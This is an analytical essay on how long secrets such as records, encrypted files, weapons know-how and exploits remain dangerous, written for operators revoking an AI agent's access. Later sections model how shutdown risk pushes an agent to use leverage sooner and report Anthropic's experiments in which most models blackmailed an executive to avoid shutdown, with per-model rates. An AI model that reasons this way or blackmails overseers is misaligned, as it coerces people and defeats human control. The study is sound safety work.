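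Laws on old records use a similar timescale. The US government keeps individual census answers closed for 72 years, under a 1952 agreement between the Census Bureau and the National Archives that Congress made law in 1978. The rule lets the government promise confidentiality, so that people answer honestly, while eventually opening the records to historians. The usual explanation for the number is that most adults in a census would be dead by then, since American life expectancy in 1952 was under 70. Many of the children would still be alive, though. People counted as five-year-olds in the 1950 census were 77 when it opened in 2022. Britain waits 100 years, by which time very few of the people counted are still alive.

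The main US health-privacy rule protects a patient's records until 50 years after death. If a woman sees a doctor at 30 and dies at 80, the record of that visit is protected for a century. The health department chose 50 years to cover the privacy of surviving relatives for about two generations. Relatives have an interest in the records because a parent's genome or inherited disease is also information about the children. The department also wanted historians to have access once it became hard to find anyone entitled to give consent.

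Stigma can fade sooner. For decades, a note in a security file that an official was gay could end the official's career, and investigators thought it exposed the official to blackmail. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from denying clearances for that reason, and the same note would frighten far fewer officials today. But stigma and legal risk can return. A record of an abortion became more dangerous in several US states after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. An operator can't predict when either kind of change will happen.

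The person can also end a threat by disclosing the secret first. Once an employee has told their employer about a gambling debt, an agent can no longer use the threat of telling the employer against them, though they may still not want their family to know. Disclosure is the only one of these endings that anyone can bring about quickly, and the company can make it easier by telling employees what the agent read and promising not to punish them for what they admit. But disclosure won't stop anyone from using a leaked Social Security number to impersonate the employee.

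### Storing encrypted files until someone can read them

A holder may also have information it can't yet read. When a browser connects to a website, the two exchange messages to agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything else with it. Anyone on the network can record the messages, but working out the key from them requires solving a mathematical problem that would take existing computers far too long. An eavesdropper can store the whole exchange until a better method or a more powerful machine appears, then work out the key and read the rest. Security specialists call this *harvest now, decrypt later*.

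The worry has mostly been about a large quantum computer, which could solve the problems behind the most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, much faster than an ordinary computer. Nobody is known to have built one large enough. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), a joint warning with two other US agencies, told organisations that attackers could be collecting sensitive data to decrypt later. By December 2026 the agency was saying that adversaries already do this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

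The owner of the data can't do anything about encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly, protects only what the owner sends after adopting it. An agent that has copied encrypted messages or backups without their keys is in the same position as the eavesdropper. Its copies are less likely to be decrypted if the owner encrypted them with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and never sent that key under RSA or a similar method. Quantum computers would help much less in breaking AES than in breaking RSA.

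For such a file, the S in the residual-leverage sum needs another factor. The file is useful at time t only if someone has broken the encryption by then and the contents still matter:

chance useful at t = B(t)·S(t)

B is the chance that the encryption has failed by time t, and the product assumes its two factors are independent. Suppose the encryption has a 5% chance of failing each year and the contents have a half-life of ten years. The chance that the file is useful is zero on the day the agent copies it, rises to about 20% after eleven years, and then declines. If the contents never lose their use, the chance keeps rising. The sum could therefore be acceptable when an operator checks it a year after revocation and become unacceptable later, with no new leak and no action by the agent.

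### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the owner's problem to three lengths of time. X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long the owner will take to move to new encryption, and Z is how long until someone can break the old kind. The owner has a problem if

X + Y > Z

The last data to go out under the old encryption leave at time Y and must stay secret until X + Y. If the encryption fails before then, there will be X + Y − Z years in which an eavesdropper can read something that should still be secret. This table gives that period for a company that needs five years to change its encryption:

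| Data | X | X + Y | Readable too early if Z = 12 | Readable too early if Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results before publication | 3 months | 5.25 years | Never | 1.25 years |
| Terms of a supply contract | 10 years | 15 years | 3 years | 11 years |
| Health record of a 30-year-old | 100 years | 105 years | 93 years | 101 years |

If Z is 12 years, the company can protect its contracts by finishing the move in two years instead of five, because contracts sent in the next two years will stop being sensitive within those 12 years. The health record would still be exposed, because even if the company changed its encryption today, anyone who recorded the file yesterday could read it 88 years too early. Moving faster only reduces the number of records exposed this way.

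If Z is only four years, data the company has already sent are also at risk. A contract sent five years ago must stay secret for another five years, one year longer than the encryption will last.

Five years may be optimistic for Y. NIST estimates that the technology sector as a whole could take 10 to 20 years to deploy new algorithms, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. The White House wants federal agencies to reduce the risk as far as possible by the end of 2030 and complete the move by 2035. Web traffic is further along. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of it, reports that 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption. Hardware is slower because owners will have to replace some devices that have the old methods built in.

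### How the last term can change in a day

Owners can choose Y and estimate X, but Z depends on what mathematicians, engineers and now AI models discover. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each company's researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet traffic relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the cryptography has. The companies had already told the US government and are withholding their methods.

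They say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They do not name the algorithms, give the cost of an attack, or say whether it would need a quantum computer. They do not claim that anyone can now read recorded traffic. They also do not say whether the weaknesses are in encryption or in digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent something. The difference matters for stored files because someone who can forge signatures can impersonate a website from then on but can't read old recordings.

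Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have informed can work out a new value of Z from this. The companies' plans are more informative. They had expected to replace their encryption several years from now, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027, and earlier for the most critical systems. In Mosca's terms, they have cut Y to about half a year, which makes sense if they are no longer confident that Z is long. Three US agencies had said on 2 December that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, while asking everyone to upgrade quickly. The two statements are consistent, because an attack that becomes practical in eight years is not immediate but would still expose most of the health records made this year.

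The new encryption may also be broken eventually. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US post-quantum standards. Specialists say the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two AI-assisted results, one that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES. Neither affected any system in use.

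Cryptographers trust an encryption method because many people have tried to break it and failed. That record is weaker evidence once much more capable attackers start looking for flaws, as is also true of old software in which past searches found no bugs. An operator can still treat an encrypted file as safe if its contents will be worthless within a year or two and it uses a current encryption standard. For an encrypted personnel or health file that has to stay secret for most of a century, it is safer to assume that whoever holds a copy will eventually read it.

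## Weapons know-how, which combines lasting facts with perishable skill

A medical record can do far less harm once the patient and their close relatives have died. A hazardous technical method, like the one in the research department's files, stays dangerous indefinitely because it depends on physics, chemistry or biology. No issuer or vendor can cancel or patch it. If it works when an agent reads it, it will still work in a hundred years for anyone with the same materials.

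Defences such as vaccines can make a method less harmful, but they can also lapse. Most countries had stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox by the early 1980s, after the disease was eradicated, so far fewer people would be immune in an outbreak today than in 1970.

Carrying out the method still takes skill that may not be in the file. Most evidence on how long such skill lasts comes from nuclear weapons programmes.

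### A legal category with no end date

US law treats information about nuclear weapons as permanently sensitive. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category of that name as all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The automatic release deadlines in Executive Order 13526 don't apply to Restricted Data. Under a 1997 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generation and Review of Documents Containing Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, a document containing such information stays classified until an authorised person declassifies it, and no date or event for automatic declassification "ever applies". The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* also requires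 a plan to prevent its accidental release when other records are declassified.

The category has no end date because officials didn't trust any date to be late enough, so someone has to decide each release. This doesn't prove that every item in the category stays dangerous. The definition covers even obsolete designs and data on civilian reactors, and the government has released a great deal of nuclear information since 1945.

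### What documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that some weapons knowledge does perish. Explicit knowledge can be written down, and anyone can copy it. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. People pass it on by working together, often for years, and it fades if nobody practises it. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might vanish. Anyone who then wanted a weapon would have to partly reinvent it, even with the old documents.

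A version of the argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The physicists who planned it thought producing the nuclear material would be the hard part, and one of them advised a friend not to join because the rest would be easy. An early plan provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, and many of the hardest problems had turned out to be practical engineering.

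MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models were approximations, and that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found it impossible. Some interviewees had a reason to exaggerate, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for experience was an argument against it. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists disputed that the skill mattered.

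The interviews contain some direct evidence that skill decays. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and people who were there recalled that, as senior colleagues left, the remaining staff came to trust their computer programs too much. After tests resumed, one showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on many of the weapons.

Countries that started with someone else's knowledge still needed years to build a weapon:

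| Programme | Start to first test | What it had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description of an American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with design |

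The leader of the Soviet team said the team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. In 1944 Britain planned for a research staff of under 400, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan still took several years to master a central part of it.

The dates alone are weak evidence, because every programme in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken by itself. The four later countries also all seem to have succeeded in their first tests, which suggests that a capable team can rebuild the skill without a teacher.

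Iraq failed to build a nuclear weapon even though it had many of the documents. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with ample money and a large technical workforce. It searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised equipment from companies in several industrialised countries. By 1991, when war ended the programme and inspectors examined it, Iraq had at least five designs, none of them final, and no weapon. One assessment called the shortage of skilled people the programme's greatest weakness. But Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, and Iraq never separated enough uranium, so missing skill doesn't fully explain the failure.

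The argument is also stronger for manufacturing a weapon than for designing one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of such weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design on paper but never had to build it. Every known programme also wanted more than a crude device. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make a crude device with little skill. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which concluded that such a group would need people with experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped the later view was right but couldn't rule out the earlier one.

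### How the United States lost and recovered Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. Production stopped around 1990, and the government later dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make more. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left.

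Staff reconstructed the process from the available records, but the new material was purer than the old. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites a Los Alamos journal, the warhead needed one of the original impurities, so staff had to change the process to restore it. The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered. If so, even perfect records of what they knew would have left out that fact.

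Production succeeded in 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay to the warheads at a year. It blamed these partly on lost knowledge, but also found that the new plant had opened about a year late and that the agency had made too little use of a pilot plant where it could have practised. Only $22 million of the extra money went on fixing production. The rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping the warhead assembly plant ready.

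In its reply, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. It conceded only that the retirements made it harder to restart production from scratch.

Either way, the organisation that had once routinely made Fogbank took about eight years to make it again. It had lost its staff's expertise, which it rebuilt with time and money. A copy of the process records in an agent's notes would have been as complete in 2008 as in 1990.

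Organisations that fear losing a skill often try to write it down, which turns some of it into text an agent can read. By 1995 the weapons laboratories were recording their designers' know-how in a secret archive because they feared the skills were being lost (Los Angeles Times, 1995). They also trained new staff with simulations and experiments. Even so, senior managers quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* said that confidence in the weapons still rests on expert judgement.

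### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

A task depends less on tacit knowledge as people build the skills it requires into machines. Early weapons programmes had to do by hand, or build for themselves, much of what later ones could buy. An AI model might reduce the need for tacit knowledge further, because it can answer a beginner's questions at every step, or look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, much as an experienced colleague would.

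*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or been short. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The study randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

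Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive and growing, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though that gap could be due to chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a gap less likely to be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

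The trial was too small to settle the question. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The test was easier than real life in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps together. It was harder in others, because they couldn't study between sessions or continue after eight weeks.

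The participants' difficulties are more informative than the headline result. Experts had expected cell culture to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so people could evidently learn some of this skill from videos. The models did worst at a task that required exact information, often giving wrong genetic sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Beginners couldn't easily spot these mistakes, though a trained person might.

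Such wrong answers are errors in explicit knowledge, and newer models make fewer of them. The trial therefore sets a rough upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners, and it would be unwise to apply that limit to the much stronger models of late 2026. In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models participants used, with extra safeguards. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

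The results fit a modest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. In 2025, beginners with good instructions and an AI assistant still usually failed at difficult laboratory work. But the difficulty varied by skill, and at least one skill was easier than experts had thought. An operator shouldn't assume that lack of skill will remain a barrier for as long as the facts in the file remain true.

### When everyone has the method

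Knowing a method becomes worthless if the method stops working, which seldom happens, and stops giving its holder an advantage if everyone else learns it too. Much of the general knowledge about nuclear weapons has lost its advantage because it became public. The US government published an official history of the bomb project in 1945. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The suit failed, drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of its guesses. By the late 1980s there was an illustrated coffee-table book on the subject. Knowledge that a spy could have sold in 1950 gave its holder no advantage by 1990, even though the weapons were no less destructive.

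As instructions spread, the first holder's advantage can shrink while the danger to the public grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups want to carry out some harmful method, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year without the instructions and a 5% chance with them. If only one group has the instructions, there will be an average of 0.24 successes a year, or about one every four years. If all 20 have them, the average rises to one a year. The first group still has a 5% chance of success but has lost its advantage over the others, and the public faces about four times the danger.

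For this reason an operator shouldn't assume that a hazardous method stops being useful once it is published, and certainly shouldn't publish one to deprive an agent of its leverage. Publishing a bug can at least prompt the vendor to fix it sooner, but publishing a hazardous method fixes nothing, and the agent could look it up again even after the operator had deleted every copy.

However, usually only the general principle has become public. If a company's file adds measurements, tested settings or corrections to a published method, an agent that has read the file still has information that isn't public. The operator should judge the file's sensitivity by what it adds to the published version.

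### Which parts to treat as permanent

A file on a hazardous method usually holds several kinds of information, and the operator can give each its own expiry:

| Part of the know-how | What could end its use | Expiry to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, designs, formulas and tested procedures | Only a defence that keeps working | None |
| Records of what went wrong and how people fixed it | Only a defence that keeps working | None |
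| The knowledge that the method works at all | Nothing | None |
| Suppliers, prices and export arrangements | New rules, closures, price changes | Months to years |
| Names of people with the skill | Retirement, death, lack of practice | Years to decades |

Records of failures deserve at least as much protection as the final procedure, but they are easy to overlook because they look like clutter. A notebook of failed attempts, or a long exchange between colleagues about why a batch went wrong, contains part of what an apprentice would learn at the bench. It may help someone who has it more than the procedure does.

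People can learn that a method works without seeing any documents. Britain's successful test in 1952 showed the French that a country smaller than a superpower could build a bomb, and their own programme followed. An agent that remembers only that the research department succeeded, and roughly how, can save someone else years of trying things that don't work.

The table has no row for hands-on skill because an agent that has only read files has none to lose. The skill belongs to whoever would act on the information, so in the residual-leverage sum it affects the harm, v, and leaves S at 1. An operator may set v low today if few people could carry out the method, but should expect to raise it as AI models and laboratory equipment improve.

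Controlling materials can lower v. For decades, the main obstacle for states seeking nuclear weapons has been obtaining the nuclear material, more than finding out what to do with it. If a method needs a rare ingredient or a specialised machine, restricting access to that item limits everyone who has the method, including people the operator doesn't know about.

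## How expiry changes when a holder uses a secret

The shelf lives in the earlier sections mostly don't account for what the holder does with a secret, but using a secret often makes it useless. A company that notices a break-in replaces the key, and a vendor that sees an exploit in an attack fixes the bug. A holder who expects this has a reason to save the secret for an occasion that matters, but it may expire while they wait.

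Governments have long had to choose when to use a secret. A government that has broken an enemy's code gains only by acting on what it reads, but each time it acts, the enemy may realise that the code is broken. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) asked when to take that risk and when to wait for a potentially more important event. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted the answer to secret ways into computer systems, such as zero-days. The same reasoning applies to any secret that its holder may lose by using it.

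### When to use a secret and when to wait

Axelrod and Iliev divide time into periods, such as years. In each period the holder sees the current *stakes*, s, the gain from using the secret now. For later periods, the holder knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The holder picks a *threshold*, T, and uses the secret whenever the stakes are at least that high.

*Persistence*, P, is the chance that the secret survives to the next period if the holder doesn't use it. It equals one minus the hazard. *Stealth*, S, is the same chance if the holder does use it. (In this section, S means stealth, not the survival curve.) The *discount factor*, w, is the value of a gain in the next period as a fraction of the value of the same gain today.

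Let V be the value of the secret to its holder at the start of a period, and G(T) the average gain on the occasions when the stakes reach T. A holder who uses the secret gains G(T) and has a chance S of still having something worth V in the next period. A holder who waits gains nothing now and has a chance P of still having it. Weighting the two outcomes by how often each occurs gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))·wPV

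and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)·w·(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the secret halves its chance of surviving, so S = P/2. Take P = 0.8 and a holder who acts on a 3 or higher. The stakes reach the threshold in four years out of six, and the average gain is then 4.5, so V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. The other values follow in the same way:

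| Threshold | V if P = 0.1 | V if P = 0.4 | V if P = 0.8 | V if P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 4.27 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.22 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 3.95 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.62 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

A holder whose secret has a persistence of 0.1 does best to use it on any roll. At a persistence of 0.8, the best threshold is 3, though 2 is almost as good. At a persistence of 1, the best threshold is 4.

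The reason is that using the secret in any one period brings in s but lowers the chance of still having it the next period from P to S. That loss is worth w(P − S)V, so the holder should use the secret whenever s is larger than the loss. At P = 0.8 the loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the holder should wait on a roll of 2 and use the secret on a roll of 3. At P = 0.1 the loss is under 0.2, so the holder should use it on any roll.

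High persistence (P) favours waiting because the secret will probably still be there when a better occasion comes, while high stealth (S) favours early use because the holder gives up little by acting. If P stays at 0.8 and S rises, the best threshold drops from 3 to 2 when S reaches 0.5, and to 1 when S reaches 0.7.

A holder also has more reason to wait when the stakes vary widely. A criminal with stolen card numbers gains about the same on any day, so has no reason to wait. In international affairs, a few occasions matter far more than the others. If the stakes on the die are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and P = 0.8, the holder should wait for a stake of at least 8, and so acts in only half of all years.

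Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because a patient attacker does nothing then. Axelrod suggests in an earlier paper that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions about opponents when the stakes are large. An agent could also wait for high stakes, so a year of routine work without incident is weak evidence about what it would do with its secrets in a crisis.

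Axelrod and Iliev expected that more effort spent searching for bugs would lower persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work later, and lead holders to use their exploits sooner. They estimated that the persistence of browser bugs over a year was close to 1. The serious Windows bugs that AI models found had a half-life of 3.4 months, which implies a persistence of about 0.09 over a year. If those figures are typical, better bug-finding has removed most of the reason to save an exploit.

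### A holder that may be shut down

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the holder can lose the secret but is always there to use it. As an extension that is not in their paper, suppose the holder is an AI agent with a 50% chance of being shut down at the end of each period, after which it can't use anything it knows. For the agent, shutdown is equivalent to the secret expiring, so P falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and S from 0.4 to 0.2.

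In the table's column for P = 0.4, the secret is worth 4.27 to the agent, about a quarter less than before, and the best threshold drops from 3 to 1. An agent that would have waited through every roll of 1 or 2 now acts at the first opportunity. A shorter shelf life thus reduces the agent's total leverage and raises the pressure to use that leverage now.

In this example, a shutdown risk of just over 2% per period is enough to lower the best threshold to 2, and a risk of about 38% lowers it to 1. The size of the effect depends on the stakes. With the die whose highest value is 32, a 50% chance of shutdown lowers the threshold only from 8 to 4, so the agent still passes up a third of its opportunities.

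An operator who announces a revocation in advance creates the same pressure, but stronger. If the agent knows it will be unable to act after a certain date, the last period before that date is the most dangerous, because the agent has nothing to save the secret for and should use it whatever the stakes. With the original figures, working backwards gives a best threshold of 2 in each of the three periods before the last one, and 3 in all earlier periods.

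The safer order is to take away the agent's ability to act, replace every credential it has seen, and only then tell it. The operator also has to keep the decision out of places the agent can read. An agent with access to the company's email may learn of its replacement from an email between two managers.

Secrecy doesn't remove the pressure altogether, because an agent that knows operators shut agents down without warning still faces some risk of shutdown in every period, as in the 50% example. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed a related problem between two armed opponents, in which each side's fear of the other's fear can make both more likely to strike first. Similarly, an operator who revokes access at the first sign of trouble may give a goal-directed agent a reason to act before any sign appears. The operator can weaken that reason by limiting what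 the agent can use.

### How well the reasoning fits Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Axelrod and Iliev applied their formula to several past operations, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge that the worm's persistence was low because it relied on four zero-days. Its stealth was high because it sped up some centrifuges in short bursts and sent normal readings to the control panel, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because a delay was worth most to Iran's opponents before Iran could build a weapon. All three conditions favour immediate use, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could.

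Shortly after Stuxnet became public, an attack that Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. The attack therefore had little stealth, which should have favoured waiting, but Axelrod and Iliev say it was used early because the stakes were high. Iran's leaders presumably wanted to show people at home and abroad that they weren't passive, and mistakes in the program suggest that its makers hurried.

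Both cases fit, but they are a weak test because Axelrod and Iliev inferred the stakes, persistence and stealth only after the attacks. With three quantities to adjust, they could have explained almost any early attack. For example, if stealth was too low to explain one, they could have inferred that the stakes were high.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, also criticise the formula for depending on quantities that are hard to measure. They think there is enough history to estimate persistence and stealth, but that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, since people in tense political settings treat every situation as high stakes. They call the threshold "immeasurable". They also object that the formula leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany discovered that someone had bugged Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and that it treats tomorrow's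 stakes as unrelated to today's.

Paulson and Griffin's version subtracts losses from gains and solves for the best date to act. If gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, the best choice is always to act immediately or never. If the gains rise and fall at random, larger swings favour acting sooner in most of their examples. But gains and losses are no easier to measure than stakes. For Saudi Aramco, Paulson and Griffin too infer the motive from the act. They calculate how large the gain would have to be to justify immediate use, then conclude that Iran must have expected a gain of that size.

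The paper sets Stuxnet's stealth (S) at 0.8 and its persistence (P) at only 0.2, which means the worm was more likely to survive if its makers used it than if they held it back. The same can be true of a program that stays in place after someone fixes the bug that let it in, or of an access key that can create longer-lasting ones, as in the ConnectWise case. When S is greater than P, using the secret doesn't reduce its future value, so the holder does best to use it immediately, whatever the stakes. Keys that can create other keys are therefore the ones to replace first.

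### Why carrying out a threat spends it

Someone with a key gains by using it, but a blackmailer gains when the target gives in to a threat to reveal a secret. The secret then stays secret, so the blackmailer can make another demand. Publishing the secret ends the threat and gets nothing from the target. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh published its post straight away, so it could no longer threaten him with publication.

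Making a threat and carrying it out differ in what Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, the chance that something can be used again after it is used. Carrying out the threat makes the secret public, so the same threat can't be used again. Making the threat keeps the secret hidden, but the target learns who has it and what they want. The target can then confess first, call the security team, or shut the agent down sooner.

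Axelrod and Iliev describe how China weakened an economic threat by using it. In September 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan. Rare earths are essential for electronics and cars, and China controlled 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China couldn't do the same again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the threat for a more important dispute, because it would probably have lasted for years if unused.

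They may have overestimated how much China lost. In 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it restricted rare-earth exports again, and some foreign carmakers had to pause production. Targets don't always fix a weakness after someone exploits it, just as companies don't always replace a stolen key.

A threat can also expire before the secret does. Suppose an executive plans to shut down an agent at five o'clock, and the agent knows that the executive is having an affair. The affair will be just as embarrassing at six, but by then the agent can't demand anything. The agent also wouldn't gain anything from exposing the affair after the shutdown, so an executive who thought it through might ignore the threat. That would be a mistake if the agent had already scheduled an email revealing the affair.

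### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

In 2025 Anthropic put 16 AI models from several developers in roughly that situation. In the scenario, as Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe it in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the model is an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Alex learns from its inbox that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. and that Kyle is having an affair.

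Most of the models Anthropic tested threatened to expose the affair. The rates below come from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, except for the Gemini 2.5 Pro figure and the last three rows, which come from Particle's news summary, *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*.

| AI model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
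| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | OpenAI | 1% |

The scenario combines high stakes with a last chance to act, the conditions under which a goal-directed holder should use a secret immediately. Some of the models' written reasoning followed this logic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one model that recognised blackmail as ethically doubtful but noted that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability", meaning its ability to pursue its assigned goal. The rates can't show whether the deadline caused the blackmail, because they include no comparison with a later deadline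 or no deadline.

Critics of the experiment can point out that Anthropic, by its own account, forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. The Decoder reports that the highest rates come from a text-only version of the test and that Anthropic tailored the scenarios to its own models. An inbox containing a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair also looks contrived.

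Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think something like that happened. Nearly all the relevant safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools. They argue that when the models faced an unfamiliar situation, they treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories tend to. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

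### Results on later AI models

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct across three scenarios, one of them blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on a set of conversations about a tenth of the size, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

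Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with methods like these, scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test and, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025), withheld the full results because the model often said it was being tested. The later scores are better evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't guarantee safety in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

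Other developers' models can still fail the original test. Sutradhar and Roger reported in November 2026 that Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model, used the affair to pressure Kyle in 121 of 240 runs. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family, did so in only 1 of 400 runs, which may reflect weaker ability more than better values.

They also tested the objection that AI models blackmail only because they suspect a test, using a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to accept facts in its prompt as true. This version blackmailed much less than the original, in 33 of 240 runs, and rarely mentioned that it might be in a test. Telling it that the mailbox belonged to a real company made no clear difference. It blackmailed in 7% to 17% of runs with this fact, depending on where in the prompt they put it, and in 11% without it. For this model at least, the artificial setting doesn't seem to explain the blackmail.

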